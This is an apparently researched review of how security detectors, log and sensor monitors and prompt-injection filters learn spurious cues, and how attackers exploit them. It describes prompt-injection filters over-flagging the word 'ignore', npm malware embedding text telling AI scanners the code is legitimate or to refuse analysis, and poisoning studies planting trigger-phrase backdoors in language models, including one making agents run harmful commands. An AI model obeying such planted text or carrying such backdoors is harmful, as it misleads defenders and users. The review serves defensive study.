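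| Model | Ordinary test | Flawed and patched pairs | Pairs, after training on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 69.3 | 41.4 | 61.6 |
| CodeBERT | 65.1 | 29.4 | 57.1 |
| VulBERTa | 63.9 | 52.7 | 60.2 |
| Average of all six | 65.7 | 43.4 | 59.8 |

A model that always gave both versions in a pair the same verdict would score exactly 50 percent. None of the six models did usefully better than that until Risse and Böhme trained them on pairs. Wrong labels can't account for the failure. If the "flawed" version in a pair contained no flaw, a perfect detector would call both versions safe and be marked wrong on one. Two hand checks of Devign found different rates of wrong labels, but at either rate a perfect detector would still score somewhere between 74 and 87 percent.

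The scores far below 50 percent are harder to interpret. CodeBERT must have classified at least 41 percent of the pairs backwards, passing the flawed version and flagging the patched one, so it was responding to some difference between the two. Patches often add code, and a model that treats longer functions as riskier would make this mistake. But reversing all of CodeBERT's predictions would have given an accuracy of 70.6 percent, above the 57.1 percent it reached after training on pairs. If the difference was that useful, it is strange that the model did not learn to use it during that training.

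Risse and Böhme also made edits that left a program's behaviour unchanged. Renaming the function or its arguments had little effect. Adding an extra function and a call to it lowered scores by 1.8 to 18.1 points, depending on the model, and pasting in code from the training set as a comment lowered them by 2.1 to 11.5. Across all the edits, scores fell by an average of only 2.5 points, so most verdicts stayed the same.

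Training on edited code recovered 69 percent of that loss when the training and test edits were the same. When they were different, the average loss grew to 3.2 points. The models had learned to ignore only the irrelevant edits they were trained on. Training on a random mixture of the other edits helped somewhat more but didn't restore the original accuracy.

The team repeated the editing tests on VulDeePecker's dataset after removing duplicates and words that revealed the label, such as "bad" in a comment above a flawed function. A model could have predicted the label from that word alone.

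### Counting variables

Simple measurements of a function's code can be about as good as a language model at finding vulnerabilities. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) computed 23 such measurements, including the number of loops, the number of local variables and the depth of nested conditions. They used PrimeVul, a dataset of about 224,500 functions with more carefully checked labels, in which the test code is newer than the training code. A classifier using all 23 measurements reached an F1 score of 20.3 percent, compared with 20.7 percent for UniXcoder, the best of five fine-tuned code models, and 4.4 percent for random guessing. A classifier using only the number of local variables reached more than 90 percent of the full classifier's score.

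The number of variables is a cue rather than a core feature, because declaring another unused variable would not make a function vulnerable. Complexity is probably the hidden common cause, since complicated functions need more variables and give programmers more chances to make mistakes. Such a cue is likely to keep working on other projects, unlike the address of a laboratory machine. It could help a team decide which functions to review first, but it can't distinguish a flawed function from a patched one with the same number of variables.

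Matching scores do not prove that the language models count variables, so Weissberg and colleagues looked for further evidence. They could largely reconstruct the measurements from the models' internal values, and adding the measurements to the models' inputs at the final stage changed the F1 score by less than 0.14 points on average. They then took earlier and later versions of each function from its project's history and compared changes in the measurements with changes in the model's output. Changes in the measurements accounted for 42 percent of the variation in output changes for UniXcoder, 38 percent for PDBERT and 25 percent for LineVul.

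The study describes this as a causal effect, but a real edit alters what a function does as well as how many variables it has, so some of the association may come from changes that should affect the models' predictions. Inserting variables that do nothing would isolate the effect better but would produce less natural code.

UniXcoder, PDBERT and LineVul each have about 125 million parameters. For the two models with about 7 billion, CodeGen 2.5 and StarCoder 2, the measurements explained almost none of the change in output. Weissberg and colleagues suspect that these larger models rely on other simple features, because a deeper understanding of the code should have produced better scores than 18.6 and 17.1 percent. Reliance on simple features has been measured only in the smaller models.

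### Tests of newer language models

General-purpose language models can explain their verdicts, so a test can check the explanation as well as the verdict. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, tested ten models, including Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. The test set contained 114 known vulnerabilities, each with its patched version and the surrounding code that earlier benchmarks left out. They used another model, GPT-5, to compare each stated cause of a flaw with a cause that human experts had verified.

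The reasoning was wrong in 30.3 percent of the correct verdicts. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly flagged a function that read beyond the end of a buffer because of a faulty copying command, but it attributed the flaw to a different command and described the faulty one as good practice. A programmer who followed that advice would leave the flaw in place. Lu and colleagues checked GPT-5's judgements against their own on a sample and found errors in 9 percent of the mismatches and 1.5 percent of the matches, too few to change the overall figure much.

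Wrong reasoning can be a sign that a model relies on a shortcut, but it isn't enough to identify one. The model may flag a function because it looks complicated and then produce a plausible reason. It may also detect a real flaw but describe it badly, since its written explanation need not match the computation behind the verdict. Changing the suspected cue and repeating the test would help distinguish these cases.

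Newer models are much better at detecting flaws in disguised code. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) compared three OpenAI models on flawed code that had been rewritten to escape detection. One set of samples was designed to fool static analysers, which search code for known faulty patterns, and the other to fool detectors based on GPT-4. The table gives the percentage of samples each model judged correctly without any hint about the flaw.

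| Model | Code disguised from static analysers | Code disguised from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 94.7 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.3 | 88.7 |

GPT-4 was bound to score low on code designed to fool it. The newer models' results are more informative, because they suggest that the changes in surface form that defeated GPT-4 no longer hide most of these flaws. But the scores appear to cover only flawed samples, so a model that flagged everything would also have scored well. Without patched versions of the same code, the test can't measure how well the models tell flawed code from repaired code.

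*PatchCon* (2026) points out that the usual measures still don't check whether a detector gives a flawed function a higher risk score than its fixed version. Risse and Böhme's results therefore can't be assumed to hold for the newest models, but neither newer study rules out the same failure.

### How many studies share the fault

Re-tests show that particular detectors or datasets have a problem, and literature surveys try to estimate how common that problem is. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from the previous ten years of the leading security conferences, looking for ten common faults. Two reviewers read each paper independently, then settled disagreements in the presence of a third. They gave authors the benefit of the doubt and considered only the papers and their appendices, data and code. They found spurious correlations in six of the 30 papers (20 percent).

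Before discussing their differences, the reviewers already agreed well, scoring 0.83 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. This score covers all ten faults together, so agreement on spurious correlations alone may have been lower.

Arp and colleagues also invited comments from 135 authors whose papers they had reviewed. The 49 who replied had worked on 13 of the 30 papers. On average they agreed with 63 percent of the findings, and all accepted that their paper might have at least one of the faults. No one replied about the other 17 papers, so the survey only partly supports the reviewers' judgements.

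*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) is a similar review of language models in security research. It covers all 72 papers that met its criteria from eight security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024, again with two reviewers for each paper. The reviewers recorded spurious correlations in 22 papers (31 percent), only two of which discussed the problem.

The increase from 20 to 31 percent doesn't show that the problem has grown, because the surveys counted different things.

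| | Arp and colleagues | Evertz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 30, chosen as representative | 72, all that met the criteria |
| Subject | Machine learning applied to security | Security uses of language models, and attacks on them |
| Spurious correlation present | 6 (20%) | 4 (5.6%) |
| Partly present | Not included in the 20% | 1 (1.4%) |
| Likely present | No such category | 17 (23.6%) |

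"Likely present" means that the reviewers thought a spurious correlation highly probable but found no explicit evidence of one. Arp and colleagues had no such category and marked a paper "unclear from text" if it left out information they needed to rule a fault out. Comparing only the papers where the fault was fully present would show a fall from 20 to 5.6 percent, which would be just as misleading. The later survey also includes studies of how to make chatbots break their rules, and these studies do not train a detector.

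The surveys are also not entirely independent. Daniel Arp, Erwin Quiring and Christian Wressnegger worked on both, and Niklas Risse, who led the work on word counts and patched functions, was a joint first author of the later one. Their experience may have made them better at spotting spurious correlations, but it may also have influenced what they considered likely.

Evertz and colleagues also found possible leakage of test data into training in 47 of the 72 papers. For 27 of these, leakage was only likely, usually because the test data had been public before the model was trained. In an experiment on flaw detection, the team put 20 percent of the test data into the fine-tuning set, and F1 scores rose by about 0.08 to 0.11. They found that about 49 percent of vulnerable functions are longer than 512 tokens, a common limit on model input. If the flaw lies beyond that limit, a correct verdict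 must be based on something other than the flaw.

### Why a silent paper can't be cleared

Arp and colleagues note that when a paper did not try to explain its model's decisions, it was often unclear from the text whether spurious correlations were present. Suppose one Android detector has learned to recognise malicious behaviour, and another has learned to recognise which market an app came from. If the test apps come from the same markets as the training apps, both detectors can reach 96 percent recall. Because that score is equally likely with or without the market shortcut, it doesn't help a reader tell whether a detector uses it.

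Counting papers that give too little information as free of the fault would bias the survey towards a low rate. If six of 30 papers clearly had the fault and another nine gave too little information, the true share could be from 20 to 50 percent. The "likely" category narrows this range by using the reviewers' judgement, but it may include some papers whose models are sound.

Explaining a model's decisions isn't always enough to show that a paper's results don't depend on spurious cues. An explanation can expose an obvious cue such as play.google.com, but it may miss one spread over many weak features, and a reader may not recognise that a plausible feature is a cue. A test in which the suspected cue no longer tracks the label gives stronger evidence. For example, the test could use malware from the same market as the harmless apps, or pair a flawed function with its patched version. Such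 a test only rules out reliance on the cues it disrupts.

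## Re-tests of monitors for system logs, sensor readings and prompts

Malware and code-flaw detectors learn from examples of both harmful and harmless programs. Monitors for system logs and industrial sensors often have no labelled examples of failures or intrusions, because these events are rare and labelling them takes a lot of work. Engineers usually train these monitors on normal records alone, and the monitors flag whatever departs from those records. Filters that screen prompts for language models, however, learn from labelled attacks.

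### Learning a coincidence without attack labels

A log monitor can learn what is normal by predicting each event from the ones before it. DeepLog, a small neural network that many studies use for comparison, flags events that don't fit its predictions. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), a survey, describes a language-model version called LogGPT. Its developers fine-tune it with a reward that depends on whether the real log entry is among its K most likely predictions.

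Instead of predicting a label, such a model uses one part of the record to predict another, such as the next event in a log or the reading of a neighbouring sensor. The correlation between the two parts is spurious if they occurred together during the recording but nothing in the system links them.

Suppose a monitor is trained on two weeks of data from a water plant, during which two pumps always ran together because one operator started both at the beginning of each shift. The monitor will learn that the pumps run together. It will raise a false alarm when a new operator starts them an hour apart. It may also miss an intruder who misuses both pumps at once, because they still run together.

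Chance alone can produce such pairs. Fifty sensors form 1,225 pairs, and if the recording is equivalent to 100 independent readings, the largest correlation expected by chance is about √(2 ln 1,225 / 100), or 0.38. A model can learn these chance correlations without labelled data.

### Simple rules on the standard log datasets

Before training, a program called a parser usually reduces each log line to an event type by removing the parts that vary, such as addresses. The research relies mainly on two datasets, HDFS and BGL. HDFS comes from a file system spread over more than 200 rented servers, and its log lines are grouped into sessions that each follow one block of stored data. BGL comes from the Blue Gene/L supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The labels in these datasets mark failures and alerts, not attacks.

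Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger examined six public log datasets in *A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets* (2023). They found that simple techniques catch most of the anomalies, and that most anomalies have little to do with the order of events, which many detectors are designed to learn.

Their code repository, *anomaly detection log datasets*, lists the figures. On HDFS, one rule was trained on 1 percent of the normal sessions and compared only how often each event type occurred, with extra weight on rare types. Its F1 score was 0.958, while a rule based on pairs of consecutive events reached 0.854. On BGL, a rule flagged any line whose event type was missing from a random 1 percent of the normal lines. It caught all but 166 of the 348,698 anomalous lines, and its F1 score was 0.993.

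For comparison, *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* (Le and Zhang, 2022) reports 0.908 for DeepLog on HDFS, and 0.980 and 0.982 for two networks that also trained on labelled anomalies. The training sets differed, so small differences in score mean little, but the counting rule was clearly competitive.

HDFS is so repetitive that memorisation alone could label almost every session correctly. According to the repository, it has 575,061 sessions but only 666 different sets of event counts, and nine of those sets occur with both labels. Giving every session the more common label for its set would get at most 230 sessions wrong. If the training and test sessions come from the same shuffled pool, a network can score almost perfectly by memorising these labels.

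### Splits by pattern and by date

Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection*, measured how much the shuffled pool helps. In their random split of HDFS, 99.95 percent of the test sessions had the same event counts as at least one training session. They then made a stricter split that kept all sessions with the same counts in the same set. For BGL, they trained on the first 70 percent of the log and tested on the rest.

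The table gives average precision, which summarises precision over all alarm thresholds. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of anomalies in the data, about 0.03 on HDFS and 0.10 on BGL.

| Input and model | HDFS, random | HDFS, new patterns | BGL, random | BGL, later period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event counts, linear | 0.991 | 0.867 | 0.987 | 0.277 |
| Event counts, random forest | 1.000 | 0.743 | 0.998 | 0.388 |
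| Event counts, XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.692 | 0.998 | 0.448 |
| Event order, neural network | 0.999 | 0.627 | 0.946 | 0.236 |
| Message words, linear | 0.982 | 0.725 | 0.916 | 0.205 |
| Message words, XGBoost | 1.000 | 0.624 | 0.992 | 0.676 |

Every model did worse under the stricter tests. The simplest model did best on HDFS, but that ranking is uncertain because the HDFS scores varied a lot between divisions of the data, with standard deviations of 0.10 to 0.24. The test is also harsher than real use in one respect, since a live file system would keep repeating its usual patterns and a detector would deserve credit for getting them right. But a lookup table could handle those patterns, so the new ones are a better measure of what a trained model adds.

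On BGL, 1,222 of the 2,746 event types first appeared in the test period. Models based on counts or order put all of them into a single "unknown" category, while those that used the message words could sometimes relate a new type to an old one. This may explain why XGBoost did best with words, though the linear model did worst with the same input.

A single split by date can also be misleading. When Xiao and colleagues tested XGBoost with event counts on four successive tenths of the log, its average precision ranged from 0.332 to 0.902. The amount of training data and the share of anomalies also changed between periods, so the experiment can't show which of these differences affected the results.

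In Le and Zhang's tests on BGL, DeepLog's F1 score fell from 0.927 with shuffled data to 0.426 with data in date order. DeepLog flagged almost every hour that contained an anomaly, but their figures imply that it also flagged about 460 of the 810 normal hours. It did so because it treats every new event type as an anomaly.

The rule that scored 0.993 on BGL also flagged unfamiliar messages, but its training lines came from the whole recording and so included nearly every kind of harmless message. Landauer and colleagues also scored it line by line, whereas one unfamiliar message was enough to make DeepLog misclassify a whole hour. Unfamiliarity stops being a useful sign of trouble once a software update introduces new harmless messages.

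Studies disagree about which models benefit most from shuffling. In Le and Zhang's tests, the models trained mainly on normal logs benefited most. The score of LogRobust, one of the networks that also used labelled anomalies, fell only from 0.981 to 0.967 when the data stayed in order. By contrast, *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* (Nyyssölä, Mäntylä and Wang, 2026) found across seven datasets that shuffling inflated the scores of supervised models but not those of its four unsupervised ones.

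How the studies measure success may explain some of this. Nyyssölä and colleagues judged models partly on how well they ranked records from least to most suspicious. If unfamiliar messages become more common throughout the test period, every record's score may rise without changing the ranking, while many more harmless records cross a fixed threshold. Their models are also much simpler than DeepLog, which could matter too.

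Some scores are inflated simply because a monitor was tested on its own training data. *TriCalRAG* (2026), a benchmark for language models that diagnose faults, first measured an F1 score of 0.913 for DeepLog using normal sequences from DeepLog's training set. The paper discarded that result and repeated the test with sequences DeepLog had not been trained on.

### Mislabelled log lines

Le and Zhang also added wrong labels to the training data. On HDFS, LogRobust's F1 score fell by 37.2 percent when 1 percent of the labels were wrong, and to 0.161 when 10 percent were wrong.

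One percent mislabelling may be more serious than it sounds, because anomalies make up only 2.9 percent of HDFS sessions. If the 1 percent refers to all training sessions, there was about one wrong label for every three real anomalies. Le and Zhang point out that repetition adds to the damage, because a mislabelled normal session may have thousands of identical copies. When they mixed a few anomalies into the training data of LogAnomaly, which learns from normal logs, its score fell only from 0.915 to 0.897.

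*LogCDM* (2026) describes a detector that learns normal behaviour first and uses labels only in a later stage. Corrupting 1 percent of those labels lowered its F1 score by 0.029 on HDFS and 0.045 on BGL. This supports keeping labels out of most of the training, but it doesn't show that LogCDM is ten times as robust as LogRobust, because the experiments on the two detectors corrupted different things.

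The public datasets contain wrong labels that nobody planted. For *RationAnomaly* (2025), five industry experts reviewed all 3,046 message templates in BGL and Spirit, another supercomputer log, and corrected the labels of 225 (7.4 percent). Of these errors, 98.2 percent were critical failures labelled as normal, such as "segmentation violation", which means a program tried to use memory it had no right to.

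Each error affects every line that matches the template, so a monitor trained on lines labelled "normal" would learn to treat such crashes as ordinary operation.

### Language models that read logs

*LLM-Enhanced Log Anomaly Detection* (2026) compared language models on HDFS, BGL and two other log datasets. Fine-tuned versions of BERT and its variant RoBERTa reached F1 scores of 0.96 to 0.99. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA-3, prompted without training on labelled logs, reached 0.82 to 0.91.

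The prompted models didn't use the benchmark's training set, so they could not have learned a shortcut from it, but their scores are still hard to interpret. Researchers have used BGL since 2007 and HDFS since 2009, so the models' original training data may have included parts of both, or discussions of them. The counting and new-event rules also did at least as well on HDFS and BGL, so even the fine-tuned models' scores don't prove that those models understood the logs.

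A language model has one clear advantage over the smaller detectors because its training has already covered most of the words. When Xiao and colleagues trained XGBoost on HDFS and tested it on BGL, the model's vocabulary covered none of the words in 91.7 percent of BGL's event types. Its average precision was 0.191, not far above chance. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which a fine-tuned GPT-3 did slightly better than other supervised methods, and its lead grew as the log sequences changed.

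A log message such as "connection refused" may be alarming on one server and routine on another, and a model can't tell which from the wording. *Log Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models via Knowledge-Enriched Fusion* (2025) found that models relying only on what they had already learned made systematically biased judgements, and that using larger models only partly solved the problem. Supplying similar entries from the system's own logs improved precision and F1 scores, at least for medium-sized and large models.

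*Next-generation cyberattack detection with large language models* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that nearly all published language-model detectors do well on one type of log or in one organisation but fail on new sources. This is a reviewer's judgement of the literature, and it doesn't separate failures caused by shortcuts from those caused by unfamiliar but relevant differences between systems.

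### Flaws in sensor benchmarks

Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, examined popular sets of time series from Yahoo, NASA and others. They claim that most of the series have at least one of four flaws, and that much of the field's apparent progress may therefore be an illusion.

A later survey, *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024), describes several such flaws in multi-sensor data. Some series have far too many anomalies. In one dataset, a single anomaly of about 34,900 time steps accounts for around 65 percent of the anomalous steps, so a detector that found only that event would have a recall of about 65 percent. Elsewhere, one "normal" step sits between two anomalous stretches, which suggests a labelling mistake.

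Anomalies also tend to come at the end of a series, so a detector can improve its score by labelling the last steps as anomalous. Position then works as a cue, much like the timestamps in Roy and Minu's network data. The survey fairly objects that machines usually run normally before they fail, so putting failures last is realistic. But a live monitor has no information about where the series will end.

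The usual scoring method, point adjustment, makes the problem worse because a detector that flags any one step of an anomaly gets credit for every step of it. Suppose a recording has 100,000 steps, including ten anomalies of 500 steps each, and a detector flags 1 percent of the steps at random. It has a 99.3 percent chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of hitting a given anomaly at least once. Its F1 score is about 0.91 with point adjustment and about 0.02 without it.

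Researchers have responded with better data and stricter scoring. Wu and Keogh released a new collection, the UCR Time Series Anomaly Archive. *PaAno* (2026) proposes a new detector and tests it on a more recent benchmark, TSB-AD, whose developers corrected inconsistent labels and made the distribution of anomalies more realistic. The paper also drops point adjustment and adds four measures that don't depend on a threshold. These changes remove known ways to score well without detecting anything, but they can't guarantee that a detector has learned how the machine works.

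### Physical relations in industrial plants

In an industrial plant, some relations between sensors follow from physics. If a tank has a floor area A, its water level h must obey

A × (change in h) = (inflow − outflow) × elapsed time,

apart from leaks and measurement error. A monitor that had learned this relation would flag readings that violated it, however ordinary each one looked by itself. A monitor that had learned only which readings usually appear together might not.

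In *No Need to Know Physics*, Erba and Tippenhauer (2020) tested four detectors from leading security conferences. They generated false sensor signals that broke physical properties of the plant, including properties the detectors were supposed to check. Three of the four detectors were vulnerable to some of these signals, although all had originally performed well. Erba and Tippenhauer conclude that the vulnerable detectors had not reliably learned the physical properties.

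The test is stronger evidence for that conclusion than a high benchmark score would be for the opposite one, because a detector that enforced a relation should have raised an alarm when the relation was broken. The test doesn't show what the detectors that failed had learned instead. The fourth detector withstood the attacks, so the failure isn't inevitable.

Monitors that use known physics also miss some attacks. Engineers can write relations like the tank equation into a monitor as rules, called process invariants, or use software to extract them from past records. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) cites Cho and colleagues' audit of SWaT, a water-treatment dataset, in which extracted invariants flagged only 13 to 16 of the 36 physical attacks. The rest could go undetected by affecting a stage without the right sensors or by staying within the normal range of noise.

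A detector limited to known physical relations will miss many attacks, while one that uses every regularity in the record may catch more of them on the benchmark by relying on patterns that won't hold in another month. High recall on SWaT is therefore a reason to check which signals the detector used, especially for attacks that violated no invariant.

### Trigger words in prompt filters

A prompt injection is text meant to make a language model abandon its instructions, for example by telling it to ignore them. Developers train filters to catch such text before it reaches the model. *InjecGuard* (2024) reports that some of these filters learned to flag text simply because it contains words like "ignore". ProtectAIv2 and Meta's Prompt-Guard both flagged a harmless sentence containing that word. The paper calls this tendency over-defence.

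The researchers also found that ProtectAIv2's attention to the word "ignore" was unusually strong. Attention shows where a model takes information from, but not how much a word changes the verdict.

The NotInject test set consists of harmless prompts that contain one, two or three words common in attacks, so every alarm is false. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) later used it to test several newer safety filters, including the paper's own, LLaDA-Guard. The table shows how many of the 113 harmless prompts each filter flagged.

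| Filter | One trigger word | Three trigger words |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 0 | 0 |
| ShieldGemma | 0 | 0 |
| WildGuard | 1 (0.9%) | 3 (2.7%) |
| Qwen3Guard | 0 | 4 (3.5%) |
| Granite | 2 (1.8%) | 12 (10.6%) |

Granite's increase is hard to attribute to chance, but the increases for WildGuard and Qwen3Guard come from only two and four prompts, respectively. The prompts with three trigger words may also differ in other ways, such as length or subject. Still, the low figures show that a filter built on a language model does not necessarily treat these words as proof of an attack.

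A filter that never flags anything would get a perfect score on NotInject, so the result only matters alongside a test of how many attacks the filter catches. *Safety Reconstructed* reports strong results for LLaDA-Guard on other benchmarks. The comparison doesn't show that newer filters have fixed the fault that *InjecGuard* found, because the newer filters it covers are general safety filters. Developers may have trained them on fewer prompt injections than a specialised filter like ProtectAIv2, giving them less opportunity to learn the shortcut.

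### Which cues recur, and in which models

Log monitors and prompt filters can both base a verdict on a single item, such as an event type or a word. DeepLog flags event types because they are new, so a software update sets off false alarms. Retraining it on recent normal logs would help. A prompt filter instead flags words associated with attacks, so a harmless question about prompt injection can set it off. The filter needs harmless training examples that contain those words, and more ordinary traffic may supply very few of them.

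Timing can distort test results for both log and sensor monitors. Shuffling a log before splitting it into training and test sets lets a model learn from messages from the test period, and putting every failure at the end of a series lets a model use position to predict failure. Prompts in a test set usually have no such order, but attackers' wording changes over time, so a filter tested on old attacks could look better than it is.

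Only the NotInject comparison tested a suspected cue directly on language models. The studies of prompted models on logs measured overall accuracy, which can't show whether a model used a good rule or a shortcut. The steep falls on HDFS and BGL come from small models, and the neural network that Xiao and colleagues tested had at most 115,105 parameters. Erba and Tippenhauer's four detectors date from 2020 or earlier, and the planted-spike experiment by Ibarra and colleagues used an 18-layer network, so neither study shows how a large model pre-trained on many time series would behave. Such a model might recognise a pump's usual rhythm from other plants' data, but it would still have to learn from local records whether two pumps share a pipe or only an operator.

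## How attackers use learned cues and memorised data

A shortcut usually fails by accident, but an attacker who knows about it can make it fail deliberately. In the example of the 1,000 flows, a detector that relied on the laboratory machine's address classified 90 percent of new flows correctly, but misclassified every flow that contradicted the cue. Such flows are rare in ordinary traffic. An attacker can send only flows of this kind, and the detector will misclassify all of them, however well it scored in testing.

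Attackers can evade a detector that relies on a learned cue because they can change the cue without weakening the attack. An attack from a new address, for example, does just as much damage. Core features are harder to change. Someone who speeds up a slow denial-of-service attack to make it look like ordinary browsing also frees the server that the attack was meant to tie up. A detector that relies on core features can still miss attacks, but evading it usually makes the attack less effective.

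Attackers may be able to plant a cue in the training data, or use one to set off false alarms until operators stop paying attention. If the model has memorised secrets, attackers can also try to recover them.

### Hiding behind a sign of harmlessness

In July 2019, two researchers at Skylight Cyber, a security firm in Sydney, got known malware past the antivirus product CylancePROTECT by adding text from a video game to the malware files. The product used a neural network to score each program from −1,000 (most malicious) to 1,000 (most benign). According to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), the network examined about 4 million features and had trained on about a billion files. Cylance had also whitelisted certain families of programs, including the game, to avoid false alarms. The researchers left the malicious code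 unchanged, but the score of WannaCry, the ransomware that disrupted hospitals in 2017, rose from −1,000 to 545.

Reported success rates differ. Vice gives about 84 percent of the files tested, while SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution* gives almost 90 percent of 384 files. The CERT Coordination Center's official notice about the flaw, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), cites rates of about 85 percent from the researchers and 50 percent from the company. The notice adds that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

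In its first statement, quoted by SecurityWeek, the company called the finding an "unvalidated potential bypass" and suggested that the researchers might have misconfigured the product. Within days, BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, confirmed the flaw but denied that it was a universal bypass. It said the technique got past one anti-malware component in certain circumstances. Its fix was to detect tampered features, detect when some features carried too much weight, and remove the features that were easiest to manipulate.

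BlackBerry was right that the bypass was not universal, since the product still caught some of the altered files. But the researchers had also run malware on a virtual machine protected by CylancePROTECT, and the product didn't stop it, so any other components active in that test did not make up for the one that failed.

BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reports that SE Labs, an independent testing firm, later altered common malware using the original technique and others, and that the updated product caught every variation. BlackBerry requested the test, and its post doesn't say how many files SE Labs used. The CERT Coordination Center expected the remaining features to leave attackers enough room for tampering. It based this expectation on other uses of neural networks, such as face recognition, and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence about whether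 files were as easy to manipulate.

Cylance had deliberately whitelisted the game, so the flaw isn't a pure case of a model learning a chance pattern. But the company's chief scientist, Ryan Permeh, described the fault as one of learning, saying the model might have overestimated how much the attributes of good files mattered. Either way, anyone could copy the game's text, which had no bearing on whether a program was harmful.

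To hide in this way, an attacker must know the cue and control the part of the input that contains it. The Skylight researchers bought a copy of the product and studied how it scored files. A detector trained on a public dataset could be easier to defeat, because an attacker can search the same data for cues without seeing the detector. Arp and colleagues found one such cue, Google Play's web address, which an Android classifier treated as a sign of safety.

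The Cylance reports describe tests by researchers, but criminals have also begun to write text for AI scanners. Koi's *Two Years, 17K Downloads* describes a malicious package on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The package contained a sentence telling any AI reader that the code was legitimate and tested. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malware Manipulates AI Detection in Latest npm Package Breach* notes that the sentence had no function in the program. Cohen's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (2026) describes more recent malware containing text meant to make a language model refuse to analyse it.

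These attempts exploit behaviour that developers trained on purpose, such as following instructions and refusing dangerous requests, rather than an accidental cue. They are better evidence that attackers are trying this than that it works. In the npm case, the trick backfired when that sentence led Koi's scanner to flag the package.

### Planting a cue in fine-tuning data

Poisoning lets an attacker choose the cue. Most of the direct evidence comes from language models, including models fine-tuned by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that trains only a small set of added weights. These weights form a file called an adapter.

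In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) inserted a single token, a date, into every training example of one class. They added the date to all 25,000 test examples, whatever their true class, and counted the model's answers.

| Model | Answered class 0 | Answered class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| Date planted in class 0 | 24,686 | 314 |
| Date planted in class 1 | 512 | 24,488 |

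The date pushed about 99 percent of the examples into class 0 in one case and 98 percent into class 1 in the other. If the classes had been "harmless" and "attack", anyone who knew the date could have controlled how the detector classified most examples. The training set was unusually favourable to the attacker, though, because the date appeared in every example of its class. In a separate test on a very small model, planting the token in only some of the examples still made the model depend on it.

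The study also tested whether larger models are more resistant to poisoning. It used heavier poisoning for this, with planted tokens equal to a tenth of the text in half of the training examples, and measured how many points of accuracy a model gained when the test examples contained the tokens too. With the smallest adapters, a 22-million-parameter model gained 20.1 points on film reviews and an 8-billion-parameter model gained 1.0. But a 24-billion-parameter model from another family gained 12.3 points, and the paper concludes that size doesn't solve the problem.

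This measure can't settle the question, because accurate models have little room to improve. A model that already classifies 97 percent of clean reviews correctly can gain at most 3 percentage points from the tokens, however heavily it relies on them. Testing all the models on reviews that carried the wrong class's tokens would have given a better comparison. The study also did not use monitoring data.

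An attacker who publishes an adapter controls all of its training data. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes public hubs that host hundreds of thousands of adapters, including some for security classification. Users often install them after at most a quick check.

Attackers can also add to a company's records, since every web request or failed login may leave a line in a log. They seldom control the labels, but they may not need to. If a company labels traffic benign unless it matches a known attack, an outsider could send months of harmless requests containing an unusual value, and the company's own labels would link that value to safe traffic. This is plausible given how companies label traffic, but neither LoRA study tried it on a live network.

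### How many poisoned documents it takes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether poisoning a model requires a fixed share of its training data. If it did, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

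With 250 documents, models of every size learned a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a trigger. They produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for the largest, so the attack's success depended on the number of documents and hardly at all on their share of the text.

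Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

Clean data may fail to dilute the attack because none of it contradicts the trigger. Harmless flows from the laboratory machine can teach a model that the machine's address doesn't prove an attack, but there are no harmless examples of a phrase that occurs only in poisoned documents. If this explanation is right, the result applies to rare triggers, and an attacker who wanted the model to treat a common port number as a sign of safety would have to outweigh all the ordinary records that contain it.

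In experiments reported in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026), poison without a trigger made models worse at predicting clean text, and the damage grew with the share of training text that was corrupted. An attacker who only wants to make a large model less accurate therefore can't rely on a few hundred documents.

Gibberish is also an easy response to learn. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive post-training, though in one experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more complicated backdoor, which makes a software agent carry out a harmful command. It survived clean post-training and grew stronger as model size increased from 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters.

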